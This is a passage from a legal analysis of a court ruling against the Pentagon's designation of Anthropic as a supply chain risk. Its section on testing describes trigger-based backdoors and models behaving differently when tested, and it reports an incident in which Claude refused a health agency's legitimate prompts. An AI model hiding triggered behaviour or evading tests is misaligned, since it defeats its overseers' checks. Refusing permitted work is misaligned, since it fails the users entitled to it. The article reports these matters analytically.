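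But "no resemblance" is too strong. The unions had also argued that the breadth of Trump's order revealed his motive, because it covered agencies with little role in national security. The Ninth Circuit replied that a president might have various reasons for including some agencies and not others, and that it need not assume "the most jaundiced, retaliatory account" of his actions. Lin did infer a retaliatory motive from the breadth of the measures against Anthropic.

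The formal designation also looks more like the union order than the posts do. Hegseth's letter to Anthropic used the neutral wording of Section 3252 and did not mention the company's public statements. The hostile passages were in Michael's supporting memorandum, mixed with concerns about military operations. The government could ask the Ninth Circuit to read that memorandum as generously as the court read the fact sheet. Anthropic's best reply would be that the fact sheet only accompanied Trump's order, while the memorandum contained the Pentagon's entire case for the designation.

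The two courts also ruled at different stages. In the union case, Judge John Owens agreed with his colleagues but wrote separately to note that they were reviewing a preliminary injunction, on a record that might later change. The trial judge there had apparently not considered whether Trump would have issued the order anyway. Lin considered that question in detail, and, as Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) noted, she ruled on a completed administrative record.

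Owens also recalled that whether the government would have acted anyway is "purely a question of fact." This could help the government in an appeal from Lin's ruling, because it would only have to persuade the Ninth Circuit that a reasonable factfinder could believe Hegseth would have designated Anthropic even if the company had stayed silent.

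## Why the court found the designation baseless

Apart from the First Amendment claim, Lin had to decide whether the Pentagon had any sound basis for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Administrative Procedure Act limited her to asking whether Section 3252 gave Hegseth the power he used, whether he had followed the required steps, and whether the administrative record could support his decision. She could not replace his judgment of the danger with her own. She ruled against the Pentagon on all three questions.

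The record rested on the Michael memorandum. Michael wrote that Anthropic had gone from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to "an unacceptable national security threat." He based this partly on what Anthropic was technically able to do to Claude, and partly on the company's conduct, which he took as a sign that it might use that ability.

### Shutting off or altering Claude during an operation

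Michael mainly feared that Anthropic would make Claude stop working or take "some other disastrous action that would put our warfighters lives in danger." He thought Anthropic might do this during an operation if it believed the military had crossed one of the company's limits. In a March filing quoted in Dawn's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says*, the government added that Anthropic would make that judgment "in its discretion."

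After Anthropic delivers Claude Gov, it can neither reach the model nor see what users type. The fear would make sense for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can cut off a customer at any time. A trained language model is essentially a very large file of numbers. Answering a prompt uses those numbers without changing them, so a deployed copy stays as it was when delivered.

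Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told the appeals court in Washington it had no "kill switch." Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said the same in sworn declarations. Michael named no technical means Anthropic could use to interfere, and the government's lawyers did not argue that his memorandum put the company's account in dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated their silence as a concession that the risk was "entirely unfounded." By the summer, the lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern."

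The Pentagon had a more realistic worry about its dependence on Anthropic. In March, Michael publicly recalled a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how indispensable the company was and saw the risk of losing access (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). Anthropic could have declined to renew a contract or supply the next model, but any important supplier can do that, and the usual protection is a second supplier. Excluding Anthropic also made the Pentagon give up the product it was afraid of losing.

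### Backdoors and degradation

Michael also warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party," and that biases or backdoors might be hidden inside it. A backdoor usually means a secret way into a running system. Nobody offered evidence that Claude Gov had one, and Anthropic's undisputed account that it lacked access is evidence against one.

AI researchers also use the word "backdoor" for a behavior that someone has trained into a model and that only a particular input triggers. This kind of backdoor would be part of the delivered file, so it would work without any connection to Anthropic and even though a deployed model never changes. The Pentagon would have to find it by testing or trust the company not to have put it there.

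Michael's remaining technical point was that Claude could "drift," or "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. This was mistaken, because Anthropic cannot introduce data into a deployed model, and the model does not degrade by itself. It may become out of date as the world changes, but a new version would fix that.

Each new version is a separate model, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it before it replaces the old one. They give the model prompts that imitate the work it will do, and compare its answers with answers from earlier models and from people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

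Michael did not mention this testing in his memorandum or explain why it would miss drift or hidden biases. The omission is surprising because the Pentagon had been using Claude since 2024 and took part in the tests. The Pentagon's engineers could presumably have corrected most of his technical claims before Hegseth relied on them.

Lin had to be careful with Anthropic's declarations, because a judge cannot usually fault an agency for overlooking evidence it never had. She used Ramasamy's statement only as background on the technology, which the pre-decision documents did not address, and said she would have reached the same result without it. The government complained that Anthropic should have sent the statement to the Pentagon instead of filing it in court. Lin answered that Anthropic had not known the reasons for its designation until it sued. The government had also relied on Ramasamy's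 account of the testing in its own brief and had added two of Michael's later declarations to the record.

### The alleged "approval role"

According to Michael, Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain." He gave no basis for this in the memorandum, but in his declaration of 24 March he based it on the disputed meeting of 4 December and the phone calls for permission that he said Anthropic had wanted.

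Lin read Michael's own account as describing an offer to make exceptions to the limits. Even on that version, Anthropic would have had a say only when the Pentagon wanted to do something the contract prohibited. Amodei denied wanting a larger role. In a statement Anthropic published on 5 March, he wrote that the company had never believed it should "be involved in operational decision-making." He wrote this after the designation, when he had a strong motive to say it, but it matches what he had said publicly on 26 February.

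If Anthropic did ask commanders to call it while missiles were in the air, the Pentagon had a good reason to reject the contract. But making that request during negotiations would not have given Anthropic any means of interfering with an operation, and the Pentagon was free to say no.

### The question about a military operation

Michael's last reason was that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations, although the existing contract with the main contractor clearly permitted that use. In his 17 March declaration, he said an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The incident resembles the reported exchange with Palantir after the capture of Maduro.

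The record did not show what the executive had asked. The question could have been whether Claude was good enough for the task, or whether the operation was legal or moral. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use in the operation. Before Trump and Hegseth acted, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

At the July hearing, Harlow gave the incident more weight. According to Parloff, Harlow said that the contractor itself had become concerned that anyone would ask such a question, and that an executive had no business asking how or why the military was using the technology. He thought the question revealed a "corporate moral judgment" that Anthropic might build into a later model. He also said Michael had doubts about how classified details were being protected.

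If the executive objected on moral grounds, the Pentagon had some reason to ask Anthropic about it. It apparently asked, and Amodei gave a reassuring answer. Officials might still have doubted his word, but no fact in the record contradicted it. Lin had evidence of only a single question, whose content was unknown, and of no action that followed from it.

### The trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

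The government's other example was the 2025 incident in which Claude refused some of the health agency's prompts. Michael cited it in both of his March declarations. Harlow said at the hearing that a similar refusal in a military setting could endanger soldiers and civilians.

This incident is better evidence than the question about the operation, because Claude did fail a government user. It shows that a developer's safety measures can interfere with legitimate work even when nobody intends harm. But the incident involved the more restricted commercial model, the agency's staff could see the refusals, and an email in the negotiation file described the problem as "now almost resolved." A visible fault that the supplier helps to fix is a reason to test a product thoroughly, but it is weak evidence that the supplier would deliberately hide one.

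### The fear of a poisoned future model

The memorandum's remaining ground was Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin had already found that punishing the company for this violated the First Amendment. The government also used this conduct as evidence of what Anthropic might do to a model it had not yet delivered.

The argument, which the government's lawyers called "model poisoning," was much stronger than Michael's original one. At both hearings, the government had said that AI models are opaque and that the Pentagon constantly needs new ones. Its lawyers combined these points with Anthropic's moral views and its bitter public quarrel with its customer to argue that the company might secretly train a new restriction into the next model. If the tests missed it, soldiers might discover it in combat. Harlow argued that Lin should consider the warning signs together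 because they meant more in combination than separately.

At the Washington hearing in May, Judge Katsas made the point that the Pentagon would have an unpredictable model even without a kill switch. He told Anthropic's lawyer to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time," Axios reported. Swingle, for the government, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines."

The version of the argument that Michael gave on the *All-In* podcast, two days after Anthropic received its letters, also does not require a saboteur. Semafor quoted him as worrying about a "policy bias" that came from Anthropic's "constitution, their culture, their people." The constitution describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Michael did not want Lockheed Martin to use a model trained that way to design weapons for him. The concern is sensible, since every developer's choices affect how its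 model behaves. But it is difficult to fit into a law about adversaries, because Anthropic publishes the values it trains for.

Lin rejected the poisoning argument because she could find no "articulable basis" for it, meaning no fact that officials could connect to the danger. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. She noted that many suppliers of military software could also slip an unwanted function into an update. Only the Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart, so that distrust needed a basis in fact.

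The judge did not think the government had supplied a basis for the designation. Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms, and one executive had asked a question. She saw an unexplained "inferential leap" from these facts to the idea that the company would secretly poison its models. She thought sabotage would be "a surprising culmination" to months of cordial negotiations. The government also did not cite any tampering found in the Pentagon's audit.

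The Pentagon decides when to deploy later models of Claude. If it distrusted the next version, it could keep the old one or switch to another company. That is a good answer for the Pentagon's own purchases, but a less complete one for other contractors' products, which might contain Claude without the Pentagon having chosen it.

Lin wanted some sign that pointed toward sabotage rather than stubbornness, though she did not require proof of an attempt. Security officials could fairly object that they have to act on predictions, and that a supplier planning sabotage would be unlikely to leave evidence of it. But without Lin's requirement, officials could use the same argument against any AI company they disliked. The appeals court in Washington was less demanding, and in September it found "ample support" for the designation under Section 4713, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court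 upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

### Can testing find hidden behavior?

Lin wrote that the government had offered nothing to counter Anthropic's evidence that the existing tests could find any vulnerabilities the company introduced. Her finding was about the evidence the two sides presented, and it would be too optimistic to conclude that tests can find any vulnerability a developer introduces into an AI model.

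Researchers have trained models to behave normally until a certain word, date or situation appears, and then to behave differently. Ordinary testing can easily miss this because testers may never try a prompt that triggers the hidden behavior. Further safety training does not always remove it. Research from 2025 and 2026 also shows that some models can tell when someone is testing them, and may act differently as a result.

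Detection also improved in the same period. In experiments where one group hides a behavior in a model and another looks for it, the second group has sometimes found it. Searchers generally do better when they can study the training data or the model's internal workings as well as its answers. But no known method can show that a large model contains nothing hidden.

According to Anthropic, the Pentagon's tests rely mostly on realistic prompts. They should be good at catching a clumsy restriction, which would make a model refuse ordinary military tasks. They would be much less reliable against a skilled developer who wanted to hide a rare trigger. Hegseth also wants new models in use within 30 days of release, which would leave testers little time.

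The government was right that testing cannot remove the need for trust, but it did not support that point with evidence. The limits of testing also apply equally to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so they would justify stricter checks on every supplier. To single out Anthropic, the Pentagon needed a reason to think it was more likely than the others to hide something.

### The ban on contractors

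Lin began the legal analysis with Hegseth's order that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government had no defense of it on the merits. In March, its lawyer, Eric Hamilton, had disowned the post containing the order, which Anthropic's lawyer called a significant but insufficient concession, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The government later conceded that no statute authorized such a ban.

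The government argued that Lin had nothing to review. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can review only a final agency action, which completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The government asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he plainly lacked the authority to order it.

Lin thought that letting an order escape review whenever an official had no power to give it would defeat the purpose of the law, because courts could never strike down the clearest abuses. Hegseth headed the department, and he had made the ban effective immediately and called his decision final. The government acknowledged in its brief that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action." Lin also cited a 2003 case in which an appeals court treated an Environmental Protection Agency press release as a binding rule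 because it barred pesticide companies from relying on certain studies.

The post's legal effect is more debatable, since an order issued without authority binds nobody. Michael said on the podcast that if Boeing wanted to build commercial jets with Anthropic's help, it could "have at it." The Justice Department gave the court similar assurances, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. These statements support the government's claim that it never planned to enforce the ban. But Hegseth had not withdrawn the post, and as late as July Harlow suggested that the court could send the matter back so that Hegseth could clarify whether the ban existed.

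### Who counts as an "adversary"

The government made the designation itself under a statute, Section 3252, so Lin had to decide whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of supply chain risk, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael treated the contract dispute as enough to meet that definition, writing in his memorandum that by insisting on restrictive terms, Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto," and that this "triggers the legal definition of supply chain risk."

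Lin rejected that reading because Congress was concerned with covert acts and hacks, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a component. A usage limit does not subvert the Pentagon, since it is written into the contract, where the Pentagon can read it and accept, reject or negotiate it.

The government's lawyers made a stronger argument, that Anthropic's hostile statements and its question about the operation made the company more likely to tamper with Claude if it didn't get its way. The law covers the *risk* of sabotage, so they did not need to show that the usage limits were sabotage. They also asked for the greatest possible deference, because predicting such risks is the Pentagon's job.

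Lin answered that even "maximum deference" could not justify the designation without some fact suggesting that Anthropic would act covertly. She wrote that a technology supplier does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms." If distrust were enough, the secretary could designate any company he found arrogant or difficult. The limits Congress had put on his power would mean nothing, and he could avoid the ordinary rules that protect contractors from exclusion.

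In August the judge again decided the case on Anthropic's conduct, without ruling out that an American company could be an adversary. She had assumed in March that one could be. As she read the law, it might still cover a domestic supplier that, for example, hid malicious code for a foreign government.

Lin also pointed out that the designation was hardly necessary, because the Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems under its normal purchasing powers. The government replied that those powers would not stop Anthropic from serving as a subcontractor. This was its most practical argument for using Section 3252, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum, and courts generally judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted.

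She also answered that the ordinary rules already deal with risky subcontractors, but this is less convincing. The rule she quoted stops contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to companies the government has suspended or debarred. The Pentagon would first have had to suspend or debar Anthropic, which requires grounds and a procedure. The rule also exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and some versions of Claude might qualify.

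The Pentagon may have had a simpler alternative in its own contracts. The designation did not cover contractors who used Claude under a general license to write military software. Wiley Connect noted that the Pentagon could still tell contractors not to do this, but would need to do so under some other authority. If it could control such use through its contracts, it could perhaps have dealt with many subcontractors the same way.

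### Less intrusive measures and the wrong official

Alternatives of this kind are what Section 3252 requires the secretary to consider and to discuss in his notice to Congress.

Hegseth repeated the statutory phrase about less intrusive measures in several documents but never discussed any such measure. His notices to Congress didn't discuss any either. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling lawmakers that Anthropic's products presented "a significant supply chain risk" and that the designation was "necessary to protect our national security." Michael later declared that the Pentagon had considered less restrictive means, but he did not name any. Lin inferred that Hegseth had stated the conclusion without doing the analysis to support it.

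The Pentagon had also broken its own regulation, which requires the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the assessment instead. The officials who recommended the designation cited a risk analysis from the chief information officer, but the paper they attached was Michael's.

Michael explained that after several reorganizations in 2025 his office had taken over supply chain assessments for AI because of its expertise. The Pentagon had not changed the regulation to reflect this arrangement, however sensible it may have been, and Michael did not claim that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable. The breach mattered more because Michael was also negotiating the contract. Under the regulation, someone outside the talks would have made the assessment and might have questioned whether Anthropic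 could switch off a model it had no access to.

The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth had made up his mind, no congressional committee had asked for more information, and Harlow expected the same decision on a second attempt.

He may well have been right, but the legal test is stricter. An error in an agency's procedure is harmless only if it "clearly had no bearing" on the process or the result. Lin thought Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known how Claude worked. She also couldn't tell what the committees would have done with a proper explanation, since they never received one. A secretary's determination to go ahead regardless is also an odd defense, because Congress required these steps to make him stop and think.

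### One business day, and changing reasons

Finally, Lin found that the designation was arbitrary and capricious, the legal term for a decision without adequate reasoning. She relied partly on the mistakes she had already identified. She also concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext, and that officials had put them together to support a decision Hegseth had already announced.

The dates were the simplest evidence that the designation was baseless. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth's post, and Hegseth made the designation the next day. Hegseth had told his staff to designate Anthropic, not to consider whether it was a risk. The agencies had dealt with Anthropic for years without recording any supply chain concerns.

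The one earlier document was an outside company's preliminary "due diligence" report on Anthropic, dated 26 February. It shows that somebody had begun looking into Anthropic before Hegseth's post. But it came two days after he first threatened the designation, and Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

The government said officials may have a preference before they begin a formal process. It cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court accepted that the Biden administration had genuinely reconsidered its decision to end a policy of returning asylum seekers to Mexico, although it had made its preference clear from the start. Lin found that case different because the agency had taken six weeks and had already studied the question once. Speed alone would not prove bad faith in a real emergency, but the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for another six months,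 which makes it hard to believe that a few more days of analysis would have been dangerous.

The government's reasons also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it lacked access, he submitted another declaration that discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's case was about model poisoning.

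The government's later theory had some basis in its earlier documents. In its March filing, it warned that Anthropic might alter the model "either before or during" operations, and Michael wrote in his memorandum about changes by the supplier that would be hard to detect. An agency may also drop a bad argument and keep a good one. But the government hurt its case by dropping the argument at the center of the memorandum and then claiming that the designation had never depended on it.

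Lin compared this with a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The Court held that agencies must give "genuine justifications for important decisions," and that judges need not accept contrived ones. Courts rarely apply this rule because they normally take an agency's stated reasons at face value. Lin thought the haste, the missed steps and the contradictions together were unusual enough to justify applying it.

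Michael's email of 4 March was further evidence against the designation. Two days after describing Anthropic as a hostile company and a "fully mature" risk, he thanked Amodei for a quick draft and told him that they were "very close" to an agreement. He added that he hoped the new wording would work because he was running out of time. The email was outside the administrative record, but Lin admitted it under an exception for evidence of bad faith and said that her finding did not depend on it.

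A defender of Michael could say that he was trying to remove the risk by getting better terms, but that conflicts with the government's later position that Anthropic might poison a model whatever the contract said. A defender could also say that the military needed Claude badly enough to deal with a company it distrusted. That is possible, but the Pentagon would then have had strong reason to look for less intrusive measures, such as extra testing of each new version, and the record contains no sign that it did.

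Semafor reported a different sequence of events. Its sources said Amodei's leaked message to his staff, in which he attacked OpenAI and Trump, infuriated the administration and encouraged it to carry out its threat. The designation is dated one day before the leak. If that date is right, the message cannot explain Hegseth's decision and may have affected only the decision to announce the designation on 5 March. If officials were still undecided when they read the message, anger at Amodei helped settle the matter, which would have made the government's stated reasons look even less genuine.

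## The due process finding: no notice and no chance to answer

The Pentagon's technical mistakes became known only after Anthropic sued, saw the Michael memorandum and replied to it. Lin held that the Fifth Amendment required the government to hear Anthropic's side before acting. This finding did not depend on whether the company was dangerous, because even a government with good reasons for a decision may owe the other party a chance to contest them.

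The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving any person of life, liberty or property "without due process of law," and corporations count as persons. A court first asks whether the government has taken away a liberty or property interest that the amendment protects. If it has, the court decides what procedure the government had to provide, and when. At a minimum, the government must normally give people notice of what it plans to do and a chance to object before the loss becomes final.

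### The *Mathews* balance

Courts decide how much procedure the government owes by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. They weigh the interest the person stands to lose against the government's interest in keeping its existing procedure, including the burden of adding to it. They also consider how likely the existing procedure is to cause a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would help. The case for a safeguard is strongest when it would be easy to add and would prevent a serious error.

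Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California saw potentially weighty interests on both sides. Anthropic could lose its reputation and its eligibility for federal work, while the government has a very strong interest in dealing with a genuine and urgent security threat. In an earlier case about an Islamic charity and the Treasury, the Ninth Circuit had warned against weighing such interests "in the abstract." Lin followed that case and looked at what officials had done and what more they could have done.

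Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its contract terms, but officials had not shown it the factual case for calling it a supply chain risk. The formal designation came with 30 days to ask for reconsideration. Trump and Hegseth offered no such procedure for the actions they announced in their posts, even afterwards.

### Reputation and the loss of a legal right

Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, when the government damages a company's reputation, due process applies only if the damage comes with something more, usually the loss of a legal right. Losing customers as a result is not enough by itself.

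Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, traced the doctrine to a 1971 case, *Wisconsin v. Constantineau*. A police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor stores forbidding the sale of alcohol to a named woman. The Supreme Court held that she should have had notice and a hearing first. Five years later, in *Paul v. Davis*, the Court explained that the ban had been essential to that result, because the posting had taken away her right to buy liquor, which other citizens had, as well as disgracing her.

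For a contractor, the equivalent right is to be considered for government work "in common with all other persons," not to win a contract. A company can lose this right when the government formally excludes it from even one category of future contracts, and the company does not have to name a particular contract it wanted.

A company can also meet the test by showing a stigma so severe that it broadly shuts the company out of its trade. The Chinese drone maker DJI relied only on this route in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on 14 August 2026. DJI lost its due process claim, although Notice & Comment noted that it won on its claim that the Pentagon's decision was arbitrary and capricious. Lin did not need this route for Anthropic.

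Lin found the stigma in the designation, which officially labeled Anthropic an "adversary" of the United States, and in Trump's statement that the company was putting American lives at risk. The government replied that Anthropic had suffered no actual stigma, since its revenue grew in the spring. Lin discounted that growth because it came after her injunction, and she thought it was irrelevant anyway because the label's meaning did not depend on Anthropic's sales.

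The legal question was whether Anthropic's good name was "at stake," and a formal finding that a company endangers national security seems bound to affect its reputation. The government's argument was not frivolous, though, because a company can gain admirers by fighting an unpopular official.

Anthropic's loss of a legal right was easier to show. Before 27 February, the company could compete for federal work as a contractor or subcontractor. Trump then ordered every agency never to do business with it again, and Hegseth excluded it from certain defense work.

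Lin overstated the reach of the formal designation when she wrote that it made Anthropic permanently ineligible to be a defense contractor or subcontractor. Elsewhere in the ruling, she correctly described it as covering purchases for national security systems. The error probably doesn't affect the due process finding, since exclusion from one category of contracts is enough to support it.

The government also pointed out that some agencies had not complied with the orders before the injunction. Lin answered that the orders took away Anthropic's eligibility no matter how slowly officials carried them out. She extended the due process finding to every agency that had begun to comply, including some that had taken only interim steps. An agency that simply preferred another chatbot would not normally owe Anthropic a hearing, but these agencies were acting on an order that excluded the company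 permanently.

Having found a protected liberty interest, Lin did not decide whether Anthropic also had a property interest.

### The *Hesai* decision

Lin's closest precedent came nine days before her ruling, on 18 August, when the appeals court in Washington ruled for Hesai. Hesai is a Chinese company that makes lidar sensors, which use light to measure distance, mainly for driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars.

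Congress requires the Pentagon to publish a list each year of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The Pentagon may not buy from a listed company, and other laws restrict that company's access to contracts, grants and loans from the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy. The Pentagon listed Hesai in January 2024, and the company sued that May. In October the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately relisted the company, adding grounds and evidence that it had not shown Hesai.

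Hesai lost at first. MLex's *Hesai Technology denied judgment against US DOD in APA case* (2025) reported that District Judge Paul Friedman found the company had not shown that any lack of notice had hurt it. Hesai had already sent the Pentagon two letters, in March and April 2024, rebutting the main allegations.

The appeals court reversed that decision. Garcia wrote that the Pentagon should have given Hesai the unclassified material it planned to rely on, and a meaningful chance to respond, before making the listing final. The earlier letters were not enough because Hesai could not answer evidence it had not seen.

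He relied on two earlier cases about groups that the State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations. In a 2001 case brought by the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the court required the department to give notice once it reached a tentative decision, disclose its unclassified evidence and accept at least a written reply. In 2010 the court ruled for the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, which had been allowed to submit evidence for its removal from the list but not to rebut the record the department was compiling. Neither group was entitled to a trial or to see classified material.

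In Hesai's case, the Pentagon argued that national security justified acting before giving notice, because companies with advance warning might conceal their ownership or move assets into new entities. Garcia accepted that such a danger could sometimes excuse delaying notice, but said the government must show a "particularized" need. He compared Hesai's case with one in which the Supreme Court had allowed officials to seize a yacht without warning because its owner might otherwise have moved or hidden it. The Pentagon could not explain what Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew it was a target, would do with a second warning.

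He also rejected the argument that notice would have changed nothing. In the 2001 case, the court had no reason to think the groups could have changed the secretary of state's mind, but it refused to assume they could not. The appeals court sent Hesai's case back for the Pentagon to provide the missing procedure and left the listing in force in the meantime.

Lin saw "no principled basis" for treating a Section 3252 designation differently from those in these cases, and noted that the government had not suggested one. In each case, officials compiled a file, declared an organization a security danger and imposed legal consequences. The decisions from Washington do not bind a judge in California, but they were consistent with the Ninth Circuit's rule that the government needs a strong justification for skipping advance notice.

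*Hesai* came too late for either side to discuss at the hearing on 30 July, though the two older cases were already available. The government might have argued that excluding a supplier from weapons and intelligence systems is more sensitive than publishing a list of companies. Section 3252 also lets the secretary act more discreetly, whereas Congress requires him to publish the unclassified part of the Chinese list. But Hegseth had publicly announced Anthropic's designation before his department prepared the paperwork, so it would have been hard to argue that the government needed to act discreetly.

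### Review afterwards and limited disclosure

The government argued that Anthropic had enough protection after the fact because it could ask the Pentagon to reconsider, challenge the designation under the Administrative Procedure Act or sue for breach of contract. In September the appeals court in Washington accepted that prompt notice and a later chance to respond were sufficient for the Section 4713 designation.

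Lin agreed that review after the government acts can be enough in an emergency. For example, a suspected terrorist group could empty its bank accounts if the Treasury warned it of a freeze. But Anthropic had nothing comparable to move or hide. The fear of a poisoned future model was not urgent either, because the Pentagon could refuse to install a new version while waiting for Anthropic's answer.

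Even with these remedies, later review may also fail to restore a supplier's lost business. A contractor may drop the supplier as soon as the designation appears, and a court that cancels the designation months later cannot make the contractor come back.

The government also argued that Section 3252 allows the secretary to limit disclosure of information about a designation, so following the statute satisfied due process. It made this argument only for the formal designation, not for the two posts. Lin replied that Congress cannot excuse officials from a constitutional duty by leaving it out of a statute. In the 2001 terrorism case, the appeals court had found that the State Department complied with the statute at issue there and still violated the Constitution.

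The government offered no evidence that sensitive information had prevented it from warning Anthropic, and it later filed the entire administrative record on the public docket. It could have sent the company the same four-page memorandum in early March.

A secretary who did keep his reasons secret could limit a supplier's ability to challenge the exclusion, but might not be able to prevent a constitutional claim. Lawfare's commentary cited *Webster v. Doe* (1988), under which such claims survive a ban on court review unless Congress clearly intended to exclude them. The ban in Section 3252 does not mention constitutional claims.

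Section 4713, by contrast, requires an agency to notify the supplier and let it respond before deciding on an exclusion, though the agency may delay these steps when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Congress's rule is close to the one Lin took from the Constitution, and it makes it harder to argue that such notice is generally unworkable for supply chain risks.

### What notice could have changed

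The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found a serious risk of error because the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works, and Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding. Michael dropped his warning about a shutdown during an operation within a week, once Anthropic had explained the technology in court. The same explanation in early March would have reached Hegseth before he signed the designation.

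Anthropic could also have explained to the Pentagon what its executive meant by the question about a military operation. The explanation might have reassured officials or made them more suspicious, but they would have considered it when judging the question.

Notice would have done less to address the fear that Anthropic might poison a future model, because no technical explanation can prove what a company will do later, and an official who distrusts the company may also distrust its assurances. Still, Anthropic's answer would have become part of the record that a court uses to review the designation.

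Lin dealt only briefly with the best argument that Anthropic had notice, which is that it learned of the penalty from Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February, three days in advance, and had time to object. Anthropic could argue about the contract, but it could not answer a security assessment that Michael had not yet written. Hesai had been in a similar position in October 2024, when it knew that the Pentagon wanted it on the list but did not know what the new evidence was.

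### When a designation may come without warning

Lin expected that many designations under Section 3252 could lawfully go ahead without advance notice to the supplier, either because the government could show an emergency or because the target was a foreign actor with no due process rights. Her example of an emergency came from the asset-freezing cases, but the same reasoning would presumably cover a supplier that might activate malicious code or destroy evidence if warned.

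She also made an exception for a hostile party that "does not significantly rely on federal contracting." This exception is less clear. In *Hesai*, the company did not have to identify a contract it hoped to win, and the appeals court did not decide whether a company with no real interest in government work would have the same protection. The exception for foreign actors may also be narrower than it sounds, since Hesai is a Chinese company and won its case. Neither exception covered Anthropic, an American company with a substantial federal business.

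## What the court ordered and which claims Anthropic lost

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, though not against every defendant. Anthropic had sued the Pentagon, 16 other agencies and the Executive Office of the President, along with the officials who head them. The table shows whether the government won or lost.

| Defendants | First Amendment | Due process | Hegseth directive and designation | Section 558 | Separation of powers |
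|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon and Hegseth | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Won |
| Treasury, State, Energy, Homeland Security, General Services Administration, Office of Personnel Management, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Federal Housing Finance Agency | Lost | Lost | Not involved | Lost | Won |
| Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, Securities and Exchange Commission, NASA | Lost | Lost | Not involved | Won | Won |
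| Social Security Administration, Federal Reserve Board, National Endowment for the Arts, Executive Office of the President | Won | Won | Not involved | Won | Won |

The Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board, the National Endowment for the Arts and the Executive Office of the President won on every claim against them because Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence against them.

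### The claim under Section 558

Anthropic won its Section 558 claim against Treasury but lost the one against Commerce, although both agencies had removed Claude from at least some of their systems within days of Trump's post. Section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. § 558) bars an agency from imposing a sanction or issuing an order "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law." Anthropic therefore had to show that each agency had issued a final order and that no law authorized it.

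The second point followed from what Lin had already decided. She had found that the presidential directive the civilian agencies were carrying out was retaliatory and violated due process, and an order that violates a company's constitutional rights is not authorized by law. The Section 558 ruling against those agencies therefore depends on the two constitutional rulings and would lose its basis if a higher court reversed both.

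The government concentrated on the first point. It argued that the agencies had only been choosing among optional AI models, so they had issued no order or sanction, and nothing they did was final. It also argued that agencies change software all the time, and that the courts could not cope if every disappointed supplier sued. But Lin thought it mattered that one agency after another had said it was cutting ties with Anthropic to carry out Trump's directive. Anthropic lost those agencies as customers and could no longer seek their business, which does not happen when an agency just switches to another AI model.

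Lin found too little evidence that the other five agencies had made final decisions. Veterans Affairs was waiting for guidance, and Health and Human Services had announced that it "will be disabling enterprise Claude." Her ruling on the Securities and Exchange Commission is harder to explain, because staff there were told to "pull Claude off the website" and make sure nobody could use it. That sounds at least as final as the firewall blocks at Homeland Security, which lost, and Lin did not say how the two differed.

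These five agencies gained little from winning on Section 558, because they still lost the constitutional claims. An agency can violate a company's rights by starting to carry out an unlawful order, even if it has not made its own final decision.

The Federal Housing Finance Agency lost, but the injunction does not cover its work running the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as their conservator. Lin excluded that work because Anthropic did not respond to the government's argument that a federal statute stops courts from interfering with it. The injunction would therefore not prevent the agency from keeping Claude out of the two companies.

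### Why the separation-of-powers claim failed

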